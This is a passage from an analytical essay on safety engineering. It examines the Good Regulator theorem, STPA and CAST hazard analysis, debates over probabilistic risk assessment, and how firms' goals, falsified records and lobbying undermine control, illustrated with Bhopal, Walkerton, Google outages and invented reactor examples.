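| 90% | 95% | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

The general proof follows the same path as the table:

1. Suppose that a regulator has the lowest possible entropy, but in some state of the system it sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes.
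2. One of these outcomes is at least as likely overall as the other. If the regulator takes the action leading to it more often, the probabilities become more unequal, and this always lowers the entropy.
3. The entropy was already as low as possible, so step 1 is impossible. In any given state, all the actions that the regulator takes must have the same outcome.
4. The regulator can therefore keep one action for each state and drop the rest without affecting the outcome. The simplest of the best regulators has exactly one action for each state.

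Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". In the example, anyone who knows the heating is on can infer that the day is cold.

### What the theorem does not show

The title is stronger than the theorem. If the house had two identical heaters, a regulator that tossed a coin to choose between them on cold days would keep it just as comfortable, but it would not have one action per state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some of the best regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

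Their sense of "model" is also very weak. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that simply copied the system's state as its output would count as a model of it. *A Straightforward Explanation* notes that a regulator can qualify even if it ignores the system. If the house were so well insulated that it never needed heating, the best regulator would leave the heating off every day. It would count as a model because it takes one action for each state, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result "correct but trivial". Others still accept it in full. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on machine consciousness, for example, grants that regulation requires an internal model and counts a thermostat as having one.

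For Leveson's purposes, the most serious gap in Conant and Ashby's theorem is in what the regulator knows. Wentworth shows that they describe a regulator that may have only indirect information, but their proof lets the regulator's action depend on the true state of the system. The theorem therefore excludes the difference between model and process that Leveson blames for most accidents. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators did not know the true state of the valve.

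The theorem also does not cover learning. Its proof takes the rule that determines outcomes as given and compares finished regulators, with no step in which a regulator gathers evidence, makes a mistake or improves. Conant and Ashby nevertheless state in their abstract, as a corollary, that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

Two later results use a stronger sense of "model". Wentworth considers a regulator that receives information in two rounds and has to store what it needs from the first. The second round determines which problem it must solve. If storage is limited and the possible problems are varied enough, the best regulator has to store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states. Similarly, if the outgoing shift at a power station has one page for handover notes and cannot know what will go wrong overnight, it should describe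 the state of the plant.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from an invariant set like the one for the reactor, except that each element pairs a state of the controller with a state of its environment. For each controller state, an observer can treat the environment states paired with it as what the controller "believes" to be possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as new signals arrive. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but the model depends partly on the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should begin by building a model.

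Control theory has a related result, the *internal model principle*. *The Internal Model Principle* explains that people often state it as "a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment", though almost every word of that needs qualifying. For example, if a car's cruise control adds throttle only in proportion to the lost speed, the car will climb a long hill slightly too slowly, because the extra throttle depends on some speed being lost. To hold the exact speed, the cruise control has to accumulate the error over time, and the accumulated total comes to represent the steepness of the hill.

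None of these results shows that every controller needs a model in the everyday sense. Leveson's claim is nearly trivial for a thermostat, whose model can be a single reading and two settings, but it has much more content for an air traffic controller, who must remember where aircraft were and predict where they will be. The accidents are better evidence for her claim, because one can identify which belief was false and what information would have corrected it.

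### What feedback needs to correct a model

Feedback can correct a model only if the signal would have been different had the model been wrong. Suppose that operators think a relief valve sticks open 5% of the time after a command to close. A lamp wired to the command goes out whether the valve has closed or not. Seeing it go out should leave their estimate at 5%, however many times they look. Now suppose that a sensor on the valve itself reports its position correctly 99% of the time. If it reports "open", the probability that the valve is stuck becomes

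(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 84%.

If it reads "closed", the probability drops to about 0.05%. The same test applies to feedback about people. An inspection announced a week ahead shows little about how staff behave on ordinary days if they act differently when someone is watching.

The process must also change slowly enough for the model to stay reasonably accurate between updates. With no cooling, the imaginary reactor can heat up by 2.5 degrees a minute. If its computer takes a reading every two minutes and each reading arrives a minute late, the latest figure can be three minutes old and 7.5 degrees too low. The computer would have to treat a reading of 102.5 degrees as 110, the limit. Slower readings or a faster reaction would increase this 7.5-degree margin, eventually leaving the reactor no useful temperature range.

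A controller with a model of the process it controls can respond to the cause of a change before the change appears. Conant and Ashby's example is a cow in a stream of icy air. Sensors in its skin detect the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. They consider this superior to correcting errors, which can begin only after an error occurs. But the cow's body must respond to the cold air by the right amount, and only feedback from the blood can reveal that the response was too weak.

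The way a process behaves can change as well as its state. Conant and Ashby allow for this if the change is slow. Their theorem holds for any period in which the probabilities stay roughly constant, and the regulator has to change along with them. In Leveson's example, the designers of heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who would lie quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to implant pacemakers in children. The designers could not have learned from a pacemaker's own signals that their assumption no longer held. They needed a written record of the assumption, and timely reports on who was receiving the device so that they could change it.

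## How the model is put to use, and how well it works

Before designers write down what they assume about a pacemaker's patients, they have to work out which assumptions matter for safety. STPA is a four-step procedure for doing this. The example of an automatic train door, with invented details, illustrates all four steps.

### STPA on a train door

The engineers and the railway first agree on which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Here the loss is a passenger's death or injury. The hazards are that the doors are open while the train is moving or away from a platform, that they close on someone, and that passengers cannot get out in an emergency. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole train, for example that the doors must stay shut while it moves.

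Next, they draw the control structure. A computer called the door controller sends commands to a motor that opens and closes the doors. Sensors tell the controller how fast the train is going, whether it is beside a platform and whether the doors are open. The driver supervises the controller and can override it. Such diagrams stay small even for large systems. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical one for Google's software has 10 to 15 boxes.

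In the third step, the engineers ask when each command in the diagram would lead to a hazard. STPA has four types of *unsafe control action*, shown here for the command to open the doors.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller does not open the doors when the train is at a platform with a fire on board |
| Given when unsafe | The controller opens the doors while the train is moving |
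| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller opens the doors a minute after the fire alarm |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller stops opening the doors when the gap is still too narrow for a passenger |

The same four types apply to people. *Practical Implementation of System Safety Approaches and STAMP* (Crowley, 2017) gives examples from oil drilling. At the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew's decision to close the blowout preventer, the last line of defence, came too late to keep control of the well. A crew can also stop a safe action too soon, for instance by circulating drilling fluid too briefly to remove all the gas.

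The last step is to work out why a controller might take each unsafe action. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), Google lists four places to look. The controller may behave wrongly, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its command may never arrive, or the controlled process may not respond as it should. For the train door, one result written out in full is:

- Unsafe control action: the door controller gives the open command while the train is moving, which leads to the hazard of open doors on a moving train.
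- Loss scenario: the train brakes on wet rails as it enters a station. Its wheels lock and slide, so the wheel sensor reports a speed of zero while the train is still doing 20 kilometres an hour. The platform sensor reports a platform. The controller's process model therefore has the train standing at the platform, the controller opens the doors, and a passenger falls out.
- Constraint: the door controller must not give the open command until a measurement that does not depend on the wheels' rotation confirms that the train has stopped.

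No part of this train failed, since the wheels really had stopped turning. Something similar happened to an Airbus A320 in Warsaw. Its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, unless the wheels were bearing weight and spinning fast enough. The runway was so wet that the wheels slid over the water. The software therefore treated the aircraft as still airborne, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In Moscow in 2012, a soft landing in a crosswind had the same effect on a Tupolev airliner. Its pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, but the extra power pushed the aircraft forwards into an embankment.

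### Checking commands against every context

John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook, has turned part of the third step into logic. Leveson, in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, sets out his notation. HP(*h*, *a*, *c*) is true if giving command *a* in context *c* causes hazard *h*, and HNP(*h*, *a*, *c*) is true if not giving it does. A design is consistent only if there is no command *a* and context *c* for which

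HP(*h*₁, *a*, *c*) and HNP(*h*₂, *a*, *c*)

are both true, whichever hazards *h*₁ and *h*₂ are. Otherwise the controller causes a hazard whatever it does. The table applies this check to the open command. It assumes that a moving train with a fire on board should stop before anyone opens the doors.

| Train | Emergency | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Yes or no | Yes | No |
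| Stopped at a platform | No | No | No |
| Stopped at a platform | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stopped between stations | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped between stations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The design fails the check in the last row, where the train is on fire in a tunnel. The engineers could make it safe to open the doors there, for example by adding a walkway and a way to stop other trains. If they can't, they have to decide which hazard is worse. Either way, they find the conflict before the train is built.

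### Working backwards with CAST

An analyst using CAST starts from a past loss and identifies which constraint was violated, which controllers should have enforced it, and why their actions made sense to them at the time. Leveson applied CAST to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. She found that both operators and designers believed a liquid could not react with the catalyst, because nobody had repeated the original tests after the catalyst's composition changed.

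### Comparisons with older methods

Researchers have compared STPA with fault trees and two other established methods. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature differed from its intended value.

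| System | Compared with | Reported result | Link to STPA's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety system of a nuclear power plant | Fault trees, event trees, FMEA, HAZOP | Only STPA found a serious event that had already happened at a plant with this design | Two students did the STPA analysis for Leveson's side |
| Warning system of the Black Hawk helicopter | Standard aviation and military analyses | STPA found the same causes, plus design flaws and unsafe human behaviour | Leveson reports the result |
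| Positioning system of Navy escort vessels | Fault trees and a version of FMEA | STPA found additional scenarios | Leveson's side did the analysis |
| Carbon dioxide removal at a fertiliser plant | HAZOP | Only STPA found the flaws behind a later fire | Thomas is a co-author |
| Safety-critical software | Fault trees, FMEA | STPA was the most effective and the slowest | None: University of Stuttgart |

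The nuclear comparison has the most persuasive design. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies, gave every team the same drawings and told them about the event only after they handed in their analyses. Experts used the older methods, while two students applied the newer one in two weeks. But Leveson herself reports the result, and it concerns a single event.

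In the fertiliser study, neither of the two expert teams knew about the accident. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when another unit shut down. The STPA team, which was less than half the size, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well, found the missing cut-off, along with gaps in the automation and in the operators' procedures. Leveson does not say how many of the 436 actions the STPA team also recommended.

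Judging methods by past accidents puts the method used beforehand at a disadvantage. The fertiliser plant's owners commissioned the HAZOP before the plant opened and would presumably have fixed any flaw it revealed, so the flaws that later caused an accident were mostly ones HAZOP had missed. Suppose two methods each find 80% of all flaws, independently of each other. If researchers test them only on flaws the first method missed, the second will score 80% and the first zero, although they are equally good. A fair test would also include accidents that happened after an STPA analysis.

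The independent experiment gives the developers mixed support. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes how 21 students at Stuttgart learned fault trees, FMEA and STPA in tutorials and used them to identify safety requirements for software. They found more requirements with STPA but took longer. In 2018, Leveson and Thomas wrote that STPA was "much less costly" than the older methods. The two accounts may be compatible, because FMEA becomes slower as the number of components grows and so has an advantage on an exercise small enough for students. The experimenters wanted to repeat the work with professionals.

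Leveson has also become more cautious about the evidence. Her slides refer to hundreds of evaluations, all favourable. In 2026 she wrote that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones are weak. One reason she gave is that they often compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners on very simple systems. This weakness would make STPA look worse than it is.

### Google's pilot and what followed

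Google first used STPA in 2020, to prevent failures of its online services. In its published pilot study, two engineers worked part-time for five months. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), which applies the method to AI developers, quotes Google's conclusion that fixing the defects the engineers found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come first. Google was judging its own pilot, and it did so after the outages had happened, when it is easier to connect them to defects.

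A 2021 outage shows the kind of flaw Google means. The company limits how much computing capacity each of its internal programs may use, and a program called the rightsizer lowers the limit for any that regularly use less. The rightsizer received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it scheduled a cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that someone could stop it if it was wrong. But nobody had arranged for the rightsizer to notify anyone, and the service went down when the cut took effect. Google says its engineers had concentrated on calculating the limits correctly and understood much less about where the usage figures came from.

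Google's engineers have also found flaws before building a system. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes a plan for adding road closures to Google Maps. The software would compare the latest list of closures with the previous one and add whatever was new. Everyone who looked at the design approved it. Klein then asked what would happen if the software failed to add a closure, say for a parade. At the next comparison the closure would be on both lists, so the software would find nothing new and never try again to add it. The software's process model assumed that every closure on the previous list was already on the map. Five engineers found and fixed seven design flaws in about 27 hours of combined work, and the fixes only required rewriting a document.

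Google did not invent STPA, and it has a strong interest in knowing whether the method prevents outages. But Klein and Holthaus promote STPA within the company, and they taught a workshop on it with Thomas in March 2026 (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*). Google also did not have a second team review the road-closure plan for another 27 hours without STPA, and some of the seven flaws might have come to light in any discussion that long.

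### How much depends on the analyst

STPA is a way of asking questions, so two teams can get different answers. Even the first choice, how much detail to put in the control structure, takes skill. Holthaus reports that Google could not teach it adequately in a two-day workshop, and that beginners need guidance from someone experienced. Most people who attended a later three-day workshop never tried STPA on their own systems.

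The developers answer that poor analyses come from poor training. They may be right, but this makes the method harder to test, because they can attribute any bad result to the analysts. The comparisons of the nuclear plant and the fertiliser plant each involved one STPA team, so they cannot show what a different team would have found.

STPA also has no test for whether a team has found everything. Slides from Google (2025) promise a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss", whereas *STPA for Program Management* (2025), which presents a smaller analysis of a Google training programme, describes its results as "not exhaustive". Checking every command in the diagram against all four types does ensure that engineers don't skip a command by accident, but the check covers only what is in the diagram and the contexts they have thought of. The table for the train door has no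 column for a passenger standing in the doorway, so it cannot reveal that closing the doors might crush someone.

Two teams working separately could estimate how many scenarios they have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, the total is 60. Together the teams have found 50, which leaves about 10. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss scenarios that are hard to see.

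The amount of work an analysis takes varies widely. In 2005, two people who did not know the American missile defence system spent five months looking for ways it could launch an interceptor by mistake. According to Leveson, they found so many that the military delayed deployment by six months. The analysis of Google's training programme took about 50 hours, spread over four months. Teams can reduce the work by stopping early, and Klein says that his colleagues usually complete about a fifth of an analysis because they have found so much by then. This is sensible when resources are limited, but the team cannot claim that the analysis is complete.

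### The dispute over probability

STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios, and it assigns no probabilities to them. An engineer who can fix only 50 needs a way to choose which ones. In probabilistic risk assessment, the obvious rule is to start where probability multiplied by harm is greatest.

Leveson distrusts such probabilities. Engineers can count how often a type of pump breaks and expect similar pumps to break about as often, but Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random in this way. The flaw in the road-closure plan, for example, was in the design from the start, so it was not an event with a frequency. Leveson also thinks that analysts rank hazards too low when they consider them one at a time. The Black Hawk's existing safety report rated the loss of the altitude display in poor visibility as "marginal", although a crew that can see neither the ground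 nor its altitude may fly into a hillside.

The calculated figures can also be badly wrong. The manufacturer of the lithium-ion batteries that malfunctioned in 2013 had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. If 50 aircraft carried the battery and each flew 10 hours a day, they would have flown 7,000 hours in that time. At the manufacturer's rate, the chance of two or more malfunctions in those hours would have been about 1 in 4 million, so it is much more likely that the rate was wrong.

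Risk analysts can reply that even if a flaw has no frequency, the events that trigger it may have one. The train's doors open too early only when its wheels slide as it enters a station, and a railway can count how often that happens. The invented figures for the batch reactor gave a hazard in 1 batch in 5,000 although nothing had failed. Many analysts also use probability to express how confident they are, which does not require events to be random. Two malfunctions were enough to show that the battery figure was wrong, which gave it one advantage over a verbal assurance.

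They can add that ranking does not require precise numbers. If one scenario is estimated to happen once in 1,000 years and another, equally harmful, once in 100,000, their order is right unless the estimates are off by a factor of 100 relative to each other. The batteries suggest that errors this large are possible. Two malfunctions in 7,000 hours is nearly 3,000 times the manufacturer's estimated rate, though counting only the two weeks when they happened exaggerates the error.

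The practical defence of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is its long record. When Leveson's side presented its findings on the escort vessels, which had already collided twice in tests, the Navy did not act on them and, by her account, replied, "We've used PRA for 40 years and it works just fine". Within two months of entering service, a vessel ran into a submarine in one of the ways the STPA analysis had described. One collision does not discredit 40 years of experience, but the Navy had rejected a specific warning because of a general record that could not show whether this scenario was likely.

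Engineers who don't use probabilities still have to set priorities. Jeffrey Snover, Klein's colleague, calls the MIT approach absolutist because it expects engineers to deal with every scenario, as they might for a nuclear plant. Google's engineers instead consider how many ways a scenario can happen and how much it would cost to prevent. Cost is a good reason to fix something early, but the number of ways is a poor substitute for probability, since ten rare routes to a loss may matter less than one common one. Leveson lists better estimates of likelihood among the aims of her research.

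STPA helps analysts identify scenarios such as wheels sliding into a station, which they must do before they can estimate the probability. Once the scenario is listed, a frequency from the railway's records is a better basis for ranking it than the number of routes to it. The calculated total leaves out any scenario that nobody has listed, so a low total may mean only that the analysts' list was short.

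## Which goals STAMP allows the people and firms it controls

People and firms may behave differently once they know that someone is measuring what they do, because they have their own reasons to care about the result, whereas train wheels slide on wet rails about as often whether or not anyone is counting. Although STAMP uses the same terms for both, Leveson's texts show that it does not treat everything a controller acts on as a valve with no goals of its own. But the remedies she recommends work well only if the goals of the people and firms under control, and their ways of pursuing them, meet certain conditions.

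### Goals below the top level

Ashby's conditions require every controller to have a goal. The people and organisations in the middle of Leveson's hierarchy are controllers as well as controlled processes, so most of those under control must have goals.

Even a thermostat has a goal in Ashby's sense, so this argument proves less than it seems to. STAMP also has to allow for *goal-directed components*, which are parts that choose their actions by how they expect those actions to affect ends of their own.

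STAMP allows the people and firms it controls to have goals of their own. Leveson wrote in 2004 that people adapt to their environment or change it "to better suit their purposes", and that each level of the hierarchy may add objectives to those it receives from above. She also wanted anyone studying human behaviour in accidents to look at the goals and motives behind it.

In her 2011 book, Leveson distinguishes goals from motives. A goal is the end state that somebody wants, and a motive is why they want it. If a driver goes too fast in a snowstorm and slides into a telephone pole, his goal may have been to get home quickly, and his motive may have been that guests were coming and he still had to cook. In another example, which Leveson takes from the psychologist Jacques Leplat, a worker may sweep the floor because it is dirty, because the supervisor is there, or because his machine has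 broken down and he needs something to do. Someone who sees only the sweeping cannot tell which motive he has, but if he is sweeping because the supervisor is there, he will probably stop when the supervisor leaves. Investigators cannot observe motives directly, and Leveson warns that people may not know their own or may have reasons not to reveal them.

Leveson also recognises that motives affect feedback. People who report incidents to NASA's aviation reporting system can gain immunity for breaking federal rules. In a study of helicopter incidents and accidents over nine years, rule violations were by far the largest category. NASA concluded that this might reflect the wish for immunity rather than how common violations were.

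Leveson does not treat people as mechanical parts, but she usually assumes that they mean well. She writes that "most people are not malicious" and that they do the best they can with the information they have.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

Leveson takes her account of how goals lead to accidents largely from Rasmussen, whose *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes ordinary work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Past one boundary the firm fails financially, past another the workload becomes unacceptable, and past the third the work becomes unsafe.

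No procedure specifies every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compares these variations, which have no overall direction by themselves, to the random movements of molecules in a gas. But managers encourage the variations that cost less, which moves the work away from financial failure, and workers keep the ones that take less effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also push the work towards the limit of safe operation. Rasmussen calls this *migration* and considers it very likely, though not certain.

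Backup defences make migration harder to notice. If a plant has several defences against the same hazard, removing one usually has no visible effect. How far a worker can safely deviate from a procedure then depends on what other people have done to the remaining defences, which the worker may not know. Rasmussen's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where each department was trying to cut its own costs.

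Following Rasmussen, Leveson calls this kind of adaptation "an optimization process" and infers that it "should be predictable and potentially controllable". The inference is reasonable about the direction of adaptation. An analyst who knows what a firm rewards can predict which safeguards will come under pressure, but not when somebody will cross the limit. By 2011 Leveson was making the stronger claim that migration "is predictable and can be prevented" by suitable design, or detected from early signs of rising risk.

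### Bhopal

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A worker washing out clogged pipes had closed the valves between the pipes and the storage tanks, but nobody had inserted the safety disk meant to back up the valves if they leaked. Water got into a tank and reacted violently with the chemical. Union Carbide and the Indian government blamed the worker, although the company's lawyers argued that somebody had let the water in deliberately.

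Leveson looks at the preceding years instead. Demand for the chemical dropped sharply after 1981, and by 1984 the plant was running at less than half capacity. Union Carbide pressed its Indian managers to reduce their losses but did not say how. The table lists some of the changes at the plant.

| Change | What the plant lost |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration switched off to save money, leaving the chemical at nearly 20°C when the manual allowed at most 5°C | A control that kept the chemical from reacting too fast |
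| Alarm threshold raised from 11°C to 20°C | A warning that the chemical was too warm |
| No more logging of tank temperatures | A record that could have revealed a rise |
| Maintenance and operating staff cut by half | People to keep the other defences working |
| No supervisor on the second shift | A check on the pipe washing |
| No direct supervision of safety by Union Carbide from 1982 | Independent feedback to the parent company |

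Top management said that the cuts removed only wasteful spending and did not affect overall safety. People could make all of these changes without wanting or expecting a leak. The alarm is the clearest case of adaptation. Once the refrigeration was off, an alarm set at 11 degrees would have sounded constantly. The managers adjusted the alarm to suit the warmer tank instead of cooling the chemical again.

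Other defences were too weak for a large leak even when they worked. The water curtain, which was supposed to bring down escaping gas, reached 40 to 50 feet, but the gas came out of a stack 108 feet high. Pressure to cut costs had caused several of the defences to deteriorate, so their failures were not independent.

Two years before the accident, a Union Carbide safety team found leaking valves, faulty pressure gauges and workers cleaning filters without safety disks, but the plant made none of the recommended changes. A year later, the chemical engineer in charge of the unit resigned because its safety standards were falling. These warnings support Leveson's view that migration is predictable, though warnings are easier to recognise after a disaster. To judge how reliable such predictions are, one would also need to know how many plants with equally bad audits never had a major accident.

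Leveson goes further and says that if someone had inserted the disk, something else would have triggered an accident. She cites a similar leak the year before as evidence, but that leak did not end in catastrophe, so it also counts against her statement that "any slight error" would have led to a major accident. The changes at Bhopal made a disaster much more likely, but they do not show that one was certain.

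### A reactor at its limit

An example with invented numbers shows why a manager who has no wish to take risks may still end up at the limit. Suppose that a reactor producing *r* tonnes a day has a temperature, in degrees, of

100 + 2*r*,

and that the safe limit is 180. The highest safe output is 40 tonnes, since 100 + 2 × 40 = 180. The manager does not know this formula. Each morning she raises the output until the thermometer shows her target temperature. The thermometer's error changes from day to day and follows a normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 degrees.

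If her target is 180, the true temperature is over the limit whenever the thermometer reads too low, which is half the time. If her target is 174, it goes over only when the thermometer reads more than 6 degrees too low. Six degrees is two standard deviations, so this happens on about 2% of days.

| Target reading | Margin | Average output in tonnes | Share of days over the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|
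| 180 | 0 | 40 | 50% |
| 177 | 3 | 38.5 | 16% |
| 174 | 6 | 37 | 2% |
| 171 | 9 | 35.5 | 0.1% |

The manager wants output, and the heat is only a side effect. A margin of 6 degrees reduces output by 3 tonnes every day, and she usually can't see its benefit. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the days over the limit causes damage. Damage then occurs about once in 120 years with the margin and about once in five and a half years without it. If she gives up the margin, she still has an 83% chance of avoiding damage over the next year, and she may then conclude that she never needed it.

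A better thermometer may not make the reactor safer. If it has half the error of the old one, a margin of 3 degrees gives the same protection as 6 did before. A manager who halves the margin gains 1.5 tonnes a day and leaves the risk unchanged. Rasmussen expected this kind of response, writing that if designers increase the distance between normal operation and the limit, people's adaptation "will very likely compensate".

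He thought that safety campaigns could push in the opposite direction, but only while they continued. He put more hope in making the limit visible to the people doing the work and letting them learn to cope with conditions near it. This might also raise output, because people can work closer to a limit when they know where it is.

A law can also stop the drift, even if the firms' financial interests stay the same. According to Leveson, accidents while coupling wagons killed 16,000 American railway workers between 1888 and 1894. Managers blamed the workers' carelessness, although automatic couplers had been shown to work some twenty years earlier. Congress made the couplers compulsory in 1893, and by 1896 the death rate had fallen by 35%. The change eventually cost the railways an estimated $50 million. The law was unusually easy to enforce because an inspector could see which kind of coupler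 a wagon had. Enforcement is harder when a regulator has to rely on a firm's own temperature log.

### Four premises about the goals of people and firms

Leveson recommends making the limits of safe behaviour explicit, making errors visible before they do harm, and counteracting the pressures that lead people to violate constraints. Together with good feedback and accurate process models, these measures would be enough to control people and firms if four premises were true. The list is a reconstruction from her texts and Rasmussen's, and neither of them sets it out in this form:

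1. The goals of the people and firms under control conflict with a safety constraint only as a side effect.
2. They do not choose their feedback in order to mislead their controllers.
3. They do not reshape their controllers.
4. Their behaviour changes slowly enough for their controllers to learn it.

Each premise can be false while the others are true. For example, an honest firm may change its methods faster than its regulator can follow, and a firm that has made the same product the same way for decades may lie about it.

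The false chlorine records at Walkerton are one test of the premises, and lobbying is another. In her 2004 diagram of a general control structure, Leveson lists lobbying as feedback to Congress and the state legislatures, along with government reports, hearings and accidents.

### Conflict only as a side effect

Rasmussen comes close to stating this premise. In his account, accidents arise from the side effects of decisions people make while trying to meet their normal targets. The manager of the imaginary reactor fits this description, and so do the managers at Bhopal who switched off the refrigeration.

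The Walkerton operators fit it only in part. They often drank the untreated water themselves, so they clearly did not mean to make anyone ill. The low chlorine doses were a side effect of saving trouble and pleasing customers, goals that conflicted with the safety of the water only incidentally. But the operators invented chlorine readings to make it look as if somebody had taken them, which directly evaded the requirement to measure and record.

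The same is true of lobbying. A shipping company that lobbies against a stability rule wants lower costs and would much prefer its ships to stay upright, but it is deliberately trying to remove the rule. Rasmussen's remedy of making the limit visible would not help much here, because the company already knows where the legal limit is and wants to move it.

### Feedback that is not chosen to mislead

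Leveson's 2004 classification of control flaws lists four problems with feedback. The designers may have provided none, it may be lost or distorted on the way, it may arrive late, or a sensor may give incorrect information or none. All four can happen without anyone intending them. An analyst could classify the Walkerton chlorine records as incorrect information from a sensor, and Leveson would also want to know what had influenced the people who wrote them. But the category by itself suggests repairing or replacing the sensor, and a new chlorine meter would have made no difference if the operators had left it unused and continued to write 0.5 or 0.75.

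Margins do not protect against invented readings either. If the reactor's manager writes 174 in the log every day without looking at the thermometer, the log contains no information about the temperature. If her employers ordered her to keep the reading below 171 instead, she could write 170.

Feedback can also mislead when every number in it is genuine. Suppose that the reactor has three thermometers with independent errors, and the manager raises the output until the lowest reading is 174. The true temperature is now over the limit if any of the three reads more than 6 degrees too low. The chance of that is

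1 − 0.977³ ≈ 7%,

about three times the risk with a single thermometer. An auditor who compared the log with the instruments would find no false entry.

Lobbying often works like this, since a lobbyist can leave out inconvenient facts without saying anything false. Legislators know that a lobbyist represents somebody, so they can look for what is missing. The staff of Ontario's environment ministry had less reason to be suspicious, because a daily log looks like a record of measurements.

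The premise also failed at Bhopal on the night of the accident. According to Leveson, when the police and reporters called, plant spokesmen first denied that there had been an accident and then claimed that the chemical was not dangerous. She believes that many people would have survived if someone had told them to close their eyes and put a wet cloth over their faces.

### Controllers that stay as they are

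The false records at Walkerton changed what the ministry believed and therefore what it did, but not its powers, its budget or the rules it was supposed to enforce. In terms of Ashby's conditions, the records gave the ministry a wrong model of the process. It still had its goal and the means to pursue it, and could have done so if an inspector had recognised the entries as false.

Lobbying can also change a regulator's goal and its means of acting. If an industry persuades a legislature to take away the regulator's power to fine, the regulator may know from accurate feedback exactly which firms are breaking the rules and still be unable to stop them.

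Lobbying is therefore only partly feedback. Legislators learn from it, for instance when firms point out that a rule is unworkable, but under Leveson's broad definition of control, a successful lobbyist is also controlling the legislature. An analyst who follows her hierarchy has no reason to look for this, since each level constrains the one below. The analyst can still add a second loop to the diagram, with the industry as the controller and the legislature as the controlled process.

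Rasmussen did draw such influences in a map of the shipping industry, based on accidents to supertankers and car ferries. In the depressed market of the 1980s, he wrote, competition neutralised the insurers and national authorities that were supposed to keep ships safe. The industry influenced legislators, and shipowners influenced the classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards. Shipowners and the societies also worked together and did not keep legislators adequately informed.

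This differs from the drift at the imaginary reactor, where the limit stays at 180 degrees and only the manager's behavior changes. In shipping, the pressure to cut costs also affected the people who set the limits and those who checked them. More feedback through the same societies would not have been enough, because the owners had influenced them too.

### Behaviour that changes slowly enough to learn

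Even if migration has a predictable direction, a controller needs time to notice it. Suppose an honest inspector visits the reactor once a year and finds a margin of 6 degrees on the first visit. If the manager reduces the margin by one degree a year, the inspector finds 5 degrees on the next visit and 4 on the one after, and can step in. If she reduces it by one degree a month, the margin is gone after six months, and the reactor runs at its measured limit for another six months before the inspector returns.

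By this standard the ministry had plenty of time at Walkerton, where the operators invented readings for more than 20 years. But the operators could also change their behaviour within days. The utility's manager had advance notice of the 1991 inspection and had the chlorine turned up before it. More frequent inspections would not have solved this problem if each came with a week's warning. The same problem arises with the worker who sweeps because his supervisor is present. His behaviour may be perfectly regular, but the supervisor can't learn what he does when alone by standing there and watching him.

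Lobbying is a difficulty because the controllers respond slowly. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed 6 to 10 years to write detailed safety rules, by which time the technology might have changed. Any delay an industry obtains by lobbying gives the technology more time to change before the rules take effect.

One way to close the gap is to leave the details to the firms. American law's "general duty clause" requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, without specifying how. Leveson likewise describes moving control to lower levels as a common way to deal with time lags, because people there get information sooner.

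But a firm that works out the details of its own constraints has more influence over them. Rasmussen notes that under laws that leave these details to firms, safety becomes "just another criterion" in everyday decisions, which firms weigh against the others instead of treating it as a constraint. A regulator that cannot keep up with an industry may therefore have to choose between outdated detailed rules and general ones whose meaning depends largely on the firms that have to obey them.

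## Deliberate harm: whether it matters that a loss is intended

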